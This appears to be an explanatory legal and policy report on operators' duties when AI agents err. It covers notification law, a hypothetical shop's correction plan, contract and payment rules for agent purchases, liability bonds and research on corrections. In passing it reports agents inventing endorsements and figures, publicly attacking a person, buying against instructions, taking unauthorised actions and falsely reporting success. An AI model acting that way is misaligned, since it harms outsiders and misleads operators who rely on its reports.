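Several laws already require organisations to tell somebody when something has gone wrong with data or an AI system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. Its duties fall mainly on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In most cases discussed here, the operator would be the controller.

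Article 19 of the GDPR, which has the same wording in EU and UK law, requires a controller that corrects or erases personal data under the regulation to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The controller must also tell the person concerned who those recipients are, but only if that person asks.

Articles 33 and 34 deal with data breaches, meaning breaches of security that lead to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Article 33 covers reporting a breach to the data protection regulator, and Article 34 covers telling the people affected when the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

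Under laws on advanced AI, information goes mostly to governments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to a new state office within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

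New York's threshold is far above anything a purchasing agent is likely to do. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI, but only those they know about. From 2028 the office will publish its findings in anonymised and aggregated form, which will not help outsiders learn that they were affected.

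The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, a category that the Act defines. Under Article 73, the system's provider must report to the authorities. Under Article 26, a business that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. Article 73 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, since EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives that as the general application date and lists no exception for that article. But amendments in July 2026 delayed the rules on high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classifies by their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing EU product law, so there may be little to report until then.

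The reports on some systems will go to the AI Office, the EU's central enforcement body. These include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as many of the agents that model developers sell.

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 19 | The controller | It corrects or erases personal data | Everyone to whom it disclosed the data |
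| GDPR Article 33 | The controller | A personal data breach | The data protection regulator |
| GDPR Article 34 | The controller | A breach likely to put people at high risk | Those people |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident | State authorities |
| AI Act Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Public authorities |
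| AI Act Article 26 | Businesses that use high-risk systems | A serious incident | The provider and public authorities |

### False statements outside these duties

The furniture shop's agent emailed each customer a wrong price. That email disclosed nobody's personal data, and none of the rules in the table requires the shop to correct it. If the agent had instead put all the customers' addresses in the "To" field of one email, letting each customer see the others, this would probably count as a personal data breach. The shop would then have to consider whether to inform the regulator and, if the risk was high, the customers, even though a visible address may cost people less than a wrong price.

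The record about Lind shows a larger gap. If Lind is a limited company, the GDPR generally does not cover the record. If Lind is a self-employed joiner trading under that name, the record is personal data and Article 19 may apply. Once the shop corrected its own record, it would have to tell the rating service. But the shop would have to tell Lind who had received the data only if Lind asked, and Lind has no reason to ask about a record it has never heard of. Other GDPR rules might lead the rating service to tell a sole trader that it holds data about them, but the service could not explain that the record is wrong.

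The AI laws don't fill this gap. The two American laws apply to developers of the largest models. The EU's Act also covers businesses that use AI, but only for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and a shop's purchasing agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Even when a report is due, it goes to the provider and the authorities, not to a firm in Lind's position. New York's law also gives outsiders no right to sue under it. Nothing in the table would have required AI Village to tell Heifer International that its agents were inventing an endorsement, or to correct the claim with the other charities.

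Supporters of a wider duty would base it on the effect on the outsider. An operator would have to notify people after a data breach, but also when its agent had sent out a false statement about them or given them false information they might act on.

Such a duty would also need to require operators to keep a log of outward actions and review it at set intervals. New York's deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that it has. Applied to ordinary operators, the same wording would favour those who never read their logs, because they would never learn enough to start the deadline.

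### A notification plan for the furniture shop

At 09:06 the owner has noticed only the wrong price. But the agent took five kinds of outward action in five minutes, and the supplier may already be working on 200 desks. The owner can therefore delete the public notice, which needs nobody's permission, and then read the whole log before writing to the 40 customers or contacting anyone else.

The log should come from the conventional programs that carried out the agent's requests. The agent's own account is not good enough, because an agent may report success when something has gone wrong. The shop needs these details:

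- the address, time, text and delivery status of each email
- the text of the public notice, and when it went up and came down
- the order number and the supplier's confirmation
- the reference number of the import declaration
- the exact record sent to the rating service, and the service's reply
- the spreadsheet and other files the agent read before each action

Delivery status matters because an agent may write to addresses that do not exist, as the AI Village agents mostly did. The owner needs the files to find errors such as the misread number of desks. The owner discovers the mistake about Lind by checking every name in the log against the shop's orders and finding no orders from that firm.

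The shop can then order its calls by how much damage another hour's delay would do and whether the recipient could prevent it.

| Time | Who hears | How | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:15 | The supplier | Phone, then an email with the order number | Stop work on 180 of the 200 desks |
| 09:20 | The rating service | Phone, then a corrected record | Withdraw the record and find out who fetched it |
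| 09:25 | Lind | Phone, then a signed letter | Warn its own clients and check the record itself |
| 09:30 | The 40 customers | One email each | Disregard the €49 price |
| 09:35 | Readers of the public notice | A corrected notice in the same place | Disregard the €49 price |
| Once the supplier has replied | The customs authority | Its amendment procedure | Replace the declared quantity |

The shop calls the rating service before Lind because the service can stop more people from seeing the record. If two people are available, they can make both calls at once. The shop does not write to the other 360 customers on the mailing list because they never received the wrong price by email.

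The letter to Lind might read:

> At 09:05 this morning, our automated purchasing agent told the rating service that your firm had failed to deliver an order to us. This is false. We have never ordered anything from you. The agent confused your firm with another. At 09:20 we asked the service to withdraw the record and to find out who had seen it. It has withdrawn the record and is still checking who saw it. I will ring you with the answer by 17:00 today. If a client raises this with you, please show them this letter. My direct number is below.

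The letter lets Lind prove that the record was false, which a silent correction would not. Lind may need that proof because a client who has already seen the record may not notice that it has gone. In the letter, the shop also separates what it has done from what it does not yet know, and promises to report the rest by a set time. It does not name the firm that was actually late, since Lind does not need to know and the two may be competitors.

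The owner should sign the letter and include a phone number that a person answers. For a hypothetical company run largely by agents, Chan and colleagues suggest ensuring that each agent has at least one human who can answer for its actions. A notice signed by the agent would leave Lind with nobody to question. It could also direct the blame to the wrong company, as happened to Anthropic when AI Village's agents signed emails with the name of their model.

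### Objections to sending a notice

A notice is another message that nobody asked for, which is a good reason not to send one when the recipient could do nothing with it. An operator that follows 300 unwanted emails with 300 apologies has sent 600 unwanted emails. Rob Pike would hardly have welcomed a second email from AI Village explaining the first. He had no false claim to disregard, so a public apology and an end to the emails were enough. A notice would have been useful to the journalists who received invented user numbers, because they might have printed the numbers.

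A short correction should save the shop's customers time overall. If each of the 40 spends 20 seconds reading it, they lose about 13 minutes between them, while a single customer who drives to the shop for a €49 desk could easily lose an hour. The shop can reduce the nuisance further by replying in the original thread, next to the mistake, and by leaving out any advertising.

A correction can also spread the falsehood to people who never heard it. The shop can largely avoid this with the emails and the record, because it can find out who received them and correct only those people. Article 19 of the GDPR likewise directs corrections to the recipients of the data. The rating service need not write to subscribers who never looked up Lind, and a private letter to Lind spreads the falsehood only if Lind shows it to someone.

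Public posts are harder to correct because the operator does not know who read them. A second notice about the price of a desk does no harm to people who missed the first, but a public correction of an attack on a named person may send thousands of new readers to look for it. Shambaugh chose to answer his attacker in public, but another person might prefer to let the post be forgotten. The operator should take the post down at once, send a private correction to anyone it knows received it, and let the person attacked decide whether there should be a public statement.

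A third objection, likely to come from lawyers, is that a notice gives the outsider evidence against the operator. Liability insurers often forbid their customers to admit fault without permission. Some legal systems reduce this risk. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty, although a false statement about a firm may lead to other kinds of claim. The operator can also keep the notice to facts. The letter to Lind describes what the agent sent and why it was false, without discussing whether the shop was careless or what it owes.

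A retraction notice can stick to the facts and still be specific, and vagueness causes problems. Ars Technica's vague notice, for example, left some readers doubting Shambaugh's story.

Still, fear of liability may keep operators from sending notices voluntarily. Suppose the false record will cost Lind €10,000 if nobody corrects it, but only €1,000 if the shop sends a notice today. Lind has a 5 per cent chance of discovering the record unaided, and it can recover its loss whenever it knows whom to blame. The shop would then pay €1,000 if it sent a notice, but an average of only €500 (5% × €10,000) if it stayed silent. Silence therefore saves the shop €500 on average and increases the damage by €9,000.

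A penalty *F* for concealing a known mistake would make the notice the cheaper choice if

5% × (€10,000 + *F*) > €1,000,

which means a penalty of more than €10,000. If Lind's chance of finding out is only 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed €90,000, a sum that would be hard to justify for one wrong record sent by a small shop.

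## The case for binding operators through contracts and payment rules

The furniture shop could keep quiet about the false record on Lind, but it can't ignore the order for 200 desks, because the supplier will send an invoice. Supporters of contracts and payment rules think the supplier should be able to treat the order as if the shop's owner had typed it. The shop would bear the loss and could recover it from anyone who had agreed to share it, such as the agent's developer or a card company.

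The supplier sees only an order in the shop's name and has no control over what the agent may spend. The shop knows what the owner told the agent, can limit its spending, and benefits when it works well.

If suppliers could not rely on such orders, they would have to confirm each one. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 orders a month from agents, ten of them are wrong, and each confirmation call costs €2. The supplier would spend €2,000 a month to find ten mistakes, and its customers would pay through higher prices. A spending limit set by each shop would catch many of these mistakes for almost nothing. Binding the operator also gives it a better reason to check before release.

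### Contracts that no person reviewed

American law allowed programs to make contracts long before language models existed. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Section 14 of the act, enacted in Massachusetts as *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did.

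Under the Act, an electronic agent is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person's review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this covers older systems, such as automatic reordering in a supply chain, and concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases too. If the furniture shop and its supplier were both in Boston, the supplier's ordering system could accept the order at 09:01 and bind both firms before either owner saw it. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms and the effect of any mistake to other rules.

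### Whose mistakes section 10 covers

Section 10 of the Act gives people two ways to undo an erroneous transaction. The better known one protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. Suppose a woman ordering from a shop's automated website types 11 lamps when she wants one, and the site gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, and has not used or benefited from them. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, the parties cannot waive this right by contract.

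Commentators often describe the provision as a right to undo the mistakes of one's own agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that customers can reverse a transaction if the assistant gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the provision similarly.

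The wording does not plainly support this. *Effect of change or error*, the version enacted by the Arizona Legislature, applies the right to an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The mug buyer's own agent made the error, not the buyer. The Act's drafters explained that they meant the right only for errors by individuals, and that the parties' contract and the law of mistake generally govern errors by the electronic agent itself.

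A buyer has a somewhat better argument if the retailer supplies the shopping assistant, because she is dealing with another person's agent. But she would still have to show that the error was hers, for example that she gave the assistant the wrong size. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that these rules are largely untested. Their advice to let customers review each purchase before the assistant completes it makes sense on either reading.

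This right covers only individuals, so it would not help the furniture shop if the shop is a company, but a less familiar part of section 10 might. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that one can cancel if the other would have caught the error by following it too. For example, the shop and the supplier could agree that the supplier will phone the owner about any order for more than 50 desks. If the supplier skips the call and starts cutting wood for 200, the shop can cancel. The drafters meant this rule to cover errors by machines as well as people, but it helps only firms that agreed on a procedure beforehand.

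Otherwise the general law of mistake applies. In Stern and Greenwood's summary of American law, a buyer may escape a contract if she was wrong about a basic assumption, the mistake hurt her materially and she did not bear the risk of it. The seller must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note mentioning the Texas conference.

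### Unexpected actions in the UN model law

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unlike the American Act, it expressly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models do.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot disown it merely because the result was unexpected. Under UNCITRAL's guide, courts should consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited. In the case of the 200 desks, these factors point to the shop, even if another company hosts the agent.

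Article 8 offers a limited escape. UNCITRAL made it optional, partly out of concern that a special rule might interfere with countries' existing contract law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

1. The party behind the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it.

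The furniture shop's two most expensive mistakes would probably come out differently:

| | Order for 200 desks | Desk offered at €49 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the shop reasonably have expected it? | Arguably not | Arguably not |
| Should the other side have known? | Only if earlier orders made 200 look odd | Probably, since the usual price is €490 |
| Likely result | The supplier can rely on the order | Customers cannot insist on the price |

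Operators may find the condition about expectations harder to meet as evidence of agents' errors accumulates. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents took unauthorised actions in about a fifth of runs, and a supplier could argue that anyone who uses such an agent should expect some wrong orders. The shop could fairly reply that the guide directs courts to consider the particular action, and that an owner who expects occasional errors may still not expect an order for 200 desks.

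### Trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading case on mistakes between trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a firm that traded on it. In April 2017 several automatic steps combined badly:

1. Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the standing orders on its exchange. The program lost access to outside prices, and the list of open orders thinned out.
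2. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether, a cryptocurrency, that they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
3. B2C2's program had too few orders from which to work out a price, so it relied on a stored price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. The programs completed 13 trades. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin.

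Quoine noticed the trades the next day, cancelled them and reversed the entries in the accounts. B2C2 sued and won on breach of contract, and the court left the amount of damages to be decided later. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that no term of the contract gave it that power. Stock exchanges that cancel trades do so under published price rules, but Quoine had no such rule that bound B2C2.

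Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of the customers' mistake. The majority disagreed. In their view, the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the trades, and B2C2 had not known of any mistake. B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, so the judges assessed the firm's knowledge by looking at what its programmer knew and intended. They asked whether he had set the stored price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned before the trades took place. He had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if the list of orders emptied.

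Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major" database breakdown, and undoing the trades then would have harmed nobody who had relied on them.

His test suits language-model agents better. The furniture shop's owner writes an instruction and a developer trains a model, but neither decides in advance how the agent will respond to a particular offer. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when an unpredictable AI makes the contract and no person is involved at the time. Mance's test avoids this problem because it starts from what a person would have understood.

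It also leaves a seller unsure whether a sale will stand until somebody has looked at it. Mance accepted that a court might refuse to undo the trades if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. Programs can resell within seconds, so his remedy may often come too late.

### One unwanted shirt

Most unwanted purchases are too small to take to court. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The user's options depend on where she lives and how the agent paid.

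Her simplest option is to send the shirt back under the shop's returns policy. She doesn't have to prove who made the mistake, but the shop sets the conditions and she may have to pay the postage.

If she lives in the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive gives her a right of withdrawal, which generally lets a consumer cancel an online purchase of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The seller must then refund the price and the standard delivery charge. Because she needs no reason, nobody has to decide whether the agent acted with her authority. The right does not cover several things that people ask agents to buy, including airline tickets, hotel rooms for fixed dates and custom-made goods. The furniture shop could not use it for the desks, because the shop is not a consumer.

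An American who paid by credit card could dispute the charge. She would have to argue that the payment was unauthorised, because the right shirt came on time and she could not complain of faulty or missing goods. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if whoever used the card had apparent authority, meaning the seller could reasonably believe the cardholder had agreed. A buyer who gave the agent her card details weeks earlier will find it hard to show that it lacked this authority.

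The federal rules on debit cards and electronic transfers pose a similar obstacle. They generally exclude payments by a person the consumer gave account access, until the consumer tells the bank that permission has ended. Lawmakers wrote the rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag, says banks hold customers responsible for what an AI does once they have authorised it to act. When the buyer disconnects the agent, she should therefore also tell her bank that it no longer has permission.

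If the agent paid in cryptocurrency, no bank or card company can reverse the payment. An EU seller would still owe the buyer a refund if she withdrew from the purchase, but a dishonest seller could keep the money. The buyer would depend on the seller to return it, much as the operator of Lobstar Wilde depended on the man who received its tokens.

### American Express's cover and Target's terms

Some companies have started to write their own rules. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that American Express would cover erroneous purchases by registered AI agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the cover to the company's US credit cards and requires the agent to be registered and connected through the company's developer kit. The agent must also have sent American Express a record, authenticated by the cardholder, of what the cardholder intended to buy. Luke Gebb, an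 American Express executive, told Tearsheet that the system can check a purchase against this record and enforce its limits.

A customer who asked for a blue shirt and got a teal one would have such a record, but the buyer in Luitel's example might not, because she told the agent not to buy anything and so had no purchase to authenticate.

Target, the American retailer, took a different approach when it changed its terms on 22 March 2026 to deal with a shopping agent based on Google's Gemini model, TechSpot reports. If a customer lets the agent shop for her, its purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you", according to the terms Futurism quotes. She is responsible for reviewing what it does and promptly reporting anything she thinks went beyond her permission. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, also records a clause in which Target declines to guarantee that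 an agent will always act as the customer intends. Another clause lets her revoke the agent's access at any time, but this affects only what the agent does afterwards.

The two sets of terms could apply to the same purchase. Under Target's terms, the customer counts as having authorised it, but American Express might still reimburse her if she paid with a covered card through a registered agent. Without that cover she is worse off, because Target can show her bank that she agreed in advance to treat the agent's purchases as her own. Treating a purchase as authorised does not by itself remove any right to return the goods.

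Other card companies know that agents may buy the wrong item. Mastercard acknowledges that an agent asked for pants might choose teal trousers, or follow British usage and order underwear. But in November 2026, American Express was still the only card provider offering protection against agents' wrong purchases, according to Kiplinger. The protection may not have cost American Express much yet, since Fortune described the use of shopping agents as relatively limited when the protection began.

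### What payment records prove

A buyer who wants her money back needs evidence of what she told the agent. In the shirt example, the retailer has an order from her account, the company behind the agent has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Luitel points out that all three records can be accurate without anything connecting the charge to the task. One cause is that many websites accept a digital token as permission to buy. The user may have approved that token weeks earlier, and the retailer never sees her current instruction.

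Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a shared system for producing better evidence. According to Luitel, its records can show which limits the user approved and what information each participant received. If those limits had ruled out buying the shirt, the record could prove that the agent broke them. A retailer that checked the limits at checkout could also prevent a dispute by refusing the order.

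AP2 does not specify who bears the loss, how long each company must keep its records, or how anyone can retrieve them later. No record can show a wish that the user never expressed. If the furniture shop's owner had approved a limit of 20 desks, the record would prove the agent's mistake. But an order for 200 desks at €250 each would fall within an approved restocking budget of €60,000. She might even have approved 200 desks herself, if the agent had misread the spreadsheet before drawing up the limits for her to sign. Luitel proposes keeping the user's original request with the approved limits so that investigators can compare them, but this would help only if the request mentioned a number.

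Better records could also change who wins a dispute. The law of mistake and article 8 of the UN model law both depend on what the other side knew. If a supplier's system received a limit of 20 desks and accepted an order for 200, the supplier could hardly claim it had no reason to suspect an error. Some sellers may therefore prefer not to receive the limits.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, in the US Senate on 21 July 2026. The bill covers agents that have a user's authority to act in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to keep real-time records of what they do for the user. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop technical standards for checking that a user delegated authority and for keeping records that others can audit.

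Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require the companies involved to link their records, from the user's instruction to the payment. The shirt buyer could therefore still end up with three accurate but unconnected records. NIST's work on agent identity may not fill the gap soon, because its proposed first project covers agents working inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for later.

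### Caps and indemnities

Suppose the supplier has already cut most of the wood, and the mistaken order costs the furniture shop €20,000. The shop may have a claim against the agent's developer. The UN model law does not affect such claims, so the result depends on general law and on the shop's contract with the developer.

The two kinds of clause that matter most are the *liability cap*, which limits the total that one party can owe the other, and the *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, often including claims that outsiders bring against them. If the shop pays €100 a month for its agent and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the shop can recover at most €1,200, or 6 per cent of its loss.

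Developers have a reasonable case for capping their liability, since they cannot know whether a customer will use the agent to buy stationery or machinery. Covering losses in full would also raise the price. If one shop in a thousand lost €20,000 each month, the developer would have to charge every shop an extra €20 a month to cover the losses. Many shops might gladly pay that, but standard contracts may not offer them the choice.

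A developer that builds its agent on another company's model has a similar contract with that company. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers put much of the liability on the companies that build agents. These companies have to indemnify the model provider without being indemnified in return, and their liability for certain claims has no cap. Other providers' terms were more balanced. Under the harsher terms, a fault in the model can cost the shop and the agent's developer a great deal and the model provider very little. This weakens the claim that operators can pass their losses on by agreement. A large retailer can negotiate, but a furniture shop has to accept the terms or do without the agent.

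Courts may refuse to enforce the most one-sided terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on users might fail as unconscionable. Fairer standard terms would be more predictable. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted it as of May 2026. The Institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. Model terms could spare a small shop the cost of a lawyer if the developer agrees to use them.

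### Money set aside in advance

A promise to pay is worth little if the operator has no money or refuses to hand it over. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, propose that operators post a bond before their agents act. Their system works as follows:

1. The operator registers a contract that a program can read. It fixes what the agent may do, how to repair a failure, which losses count, what evidence is necessary and how to calculate the payment.
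2. The operator locks the bond in a program on a blockchain, so that neither side can take the money out alone.
3. The agent acts, and the system stores a signed receipt of what it did.
4. If something goes wrong, the system attempts the repair first and records what remains lost.
5. The affected party claims for the remainder. If the evidence is good and nobody challenges the claim within a set time, the bond pays out. Unclear or disputed claims go to an arbitrator.

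The payment is the smallest of three amounts: the remaining loss, the payout under the agreed formula and the bond. The furniture shop and its supplier might agree on €30 for every desk cancelled after work has started, up to €6,000. The supplier would then receive €5,400 for 180 cancelled desks without a lawsuit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on simulated database failures. The bonded system reduced the loss that nobody covered by an average of 49.8 per cent (95 per cent interval ±12.6 percentage points) compared with a system that only checked permissions and made local repairs. In one detailed comparison, the uncovered loss fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Bond payments covered 1,198 units of that reduction. The other 1,332 units, more than half, were avoided because stricter admission kept out more of the harmful activity.

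A conventional escrow account, where one company holds the money, produced identical losses under the same payout rules. The blockchain is useful only when the parties do not trust any one company to hold and release the bond.

Bonds also tie up a lot of money. The sample contracts require a bond of ten times the largest single payout, such as $10,000 for a limit of $1,000. For the furniture shop, ten times €6,000 would mean locking up €60,000 for a single supplier. In the tests, a bond ten times the limit covered eight failures at once but not 16. Simultaneous failures are a realistic danger with agents, since one fault can produce the same mistake in many places. Fees could also be high: at one assumed price for using the blockchain, an undisputed claim would cost about $278, more than a quarter of a $1,000 payout. The automatic payments also depend on somebody checking for false claims.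 When nobody did, uncovered losses in the simulation rose about fivefold.

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, public leaks and damage to reputation, because the parties cannot reliably limit or measure those losses beforehand. A bond could pay for the desks but not for the damage to Lind's reputation.

### Whether existing law is enough

Many lawyers see no need for a new body of law. Proskauer says the legal basis of electronic transactions is well established, and the Future of Privacy Forum argues that long-standing statutes already apply to purchases by agents. UNCITRAL likewise drafted its model law assuming that existing rules could deal with unexpected outputs. There is a good argument for this view, since courts have long handled wrong prices and quantities, and it would be odd if a buyer's rights depended on whether an employee or an agent made the mistake.

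The critics' best point is that the law of mistake often depends on what somebody knew, and when agents act on both sides, perhaps nobody knew anything when the contract was formed. The judges in Quoine split over this problem even though the programs in that case were much simpler than a language model. Luitel objects that a right is of little use to a buyer who cannot prove what she told her agent.

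Existing law is clearest on whether an agent's order can bind its operator. It is much less clear on when the operator can get out of the contract, and it largely lets whoever drafts the contract decide whether losses can be recovered from the developer. For everyday purchases, the most dependable remedy is the EU right of withdrawal, which works the same way whether a person or an agent placed the order. Extending such rights would probably help more buyers than creating a special doctrine about machines' mental states.

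Small businesses would still need other protection, because consumer rights mostly do not cover them. The furniture shop would do best to negotiate with its supplier before it connects the agent. It could ask the supplier to phone about unusually large orders and to accept cancellations within a day for a fixed fee. Many suppliers might agree, since an argument over 180 unwanted desks would take up their time and could lose them a customer.

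## Whether corrections undo what people have read

A contract can settle who pays for 180 unwanted desks, but it doesn't correct the email that told 40 customers a desk costs €49. People who trust retraction expect a second email to correct the mistake, while people who would rather hold messages back doubt that it will. A customer may never see the second email, or may read it and still be influenced by the first. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and the findings on whether corrections reach people are more discouraging.

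### Late corrections on X

On X, volunteers can write a Community Note to correct a misleading post, but readers see the note only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful. The post keeps spreading in the meantime. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that half of the reposts in the first 36 hours happen within 5.75 hours, when only 13.5 per cent of helpful notes have appeared. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median wait for a post's first helpful note was 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days to appear.

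Most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that 87.9 per cent never received enough votes for a verdict. Some of these were presumably poor notes or duplicates, so the figure overstates how many useful corrections were never shown.

Notes can work well when they appear early. The 2024 study estimated that showing every note two hours after the post went up would have cut reposts by 53.1 per cent. This estimate comes from a model and measures reposts, not readers. Someone who read the post in the first hour would have to return to it to see the note.

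The furniture shop is better placed than these volunteers because it can correct its own notice without a vote and has the addresses of all 40 customers. The delays on X are more relevant to people who, like Scott Shambaugh, cannot edit the post that attacks them.

### Citations of retracted papers

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and usually marks the paper as retracted, but it does not contact everyone who has read the paper. Later citations give some idea of how many researchers miss the notice. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined citations of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They counted only citations made after the calendar year of the retraction, which gave most citing authors time to hear about it. Of the 13,252 passages that cited a retracted paper, only 722, or 5.4 per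 cent, acknowledged the retraction.

Retraction seems to reduce how often people use a paper. In an earlier study that Hsiao and Schneider describe, 240 of 250 retracted papers had fewer citations after retraction than in an equally long period before it. But citations rarely stop altogether. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that researchers had cited 621 of 792 papers at least once after retraction, for a total of 6,327 post-retraction citations.

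Someone who cites a retracted paper may not believe it, and may know about the retraction. Some people work from a copy they saved years ago. Publicity also makes a large difference to whether citations acknowledge a retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism became notorious, and 71.7 per cent of 502 citations between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged its retraction. A correction to a rating service's record about a small joinery firm will get no such publicity.

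False findings can also spread without a citation to their source. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that followed one retracted paper through two generations of citations. In the second generation, 23 of 161 citations relied on the paper's information without citing the paper itself, so a reader who checked the references for retractions would not have found it. Something similar could happen to Lind if a subscriber to the rating service mentions the failed delivery to a colleague, because the service can tell the shop only who fetched the record.

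Journals are also slow. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted a widely shared study in April 2026, nearly a year after publishing it. An operator who finds an error in its agent's log the same morning and writes to each recipient should correct it much more effectively than a journal would. These studies apply better to public posts and shared records, where the operator does not know who has read the error.

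### The continued influence effect

Psychologists use the term *continued influence effect* for people's tendency to go on using information after somebody has corrected it. They may do so even when they remember the correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* and *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describe the standard experiment, which often concerns a fire in a warehouse:

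1. Participants read 10 to 15 short messages, one after another, about the fire.
2. An early message gives a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids.
3. A later message tells one group that this was wrong and that the liquids did not cause the fire. A second group never gets the correction, and a third never reads about the liquids at all.
4. Everyone answers questions that require some reasoning, such as what could have caused the explosions, and others that test their memory of the messages.
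5. The researchers compare how far each group's answers rely on the liquids.

The corrected group usually relies on the liquids less than the uncorrected group, but often more than the group that never read about them. This remaining difference is called the continued influence effect.

One explanation is that the correction leaves participants knowing that there was a fire but not why, so they fall back on the only cause they have heard. Experimenters can often reduce or remove the effect by supplying another cause, such as arson.

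Correcting a wrong price or appointment leaves no such gap, because the right information takes its place, as when a shop replaces €49 with €490. The experiment more closely resembles a case where an agent gives a false reason for something that really happened, such as blaming a late delivery on a supplier who was not involved.

### How much belief a correction removes

Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction depend on which studies researchers combine. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect, a correlation of 0.05 between having read the misinformation and being influenced by it after the correction.

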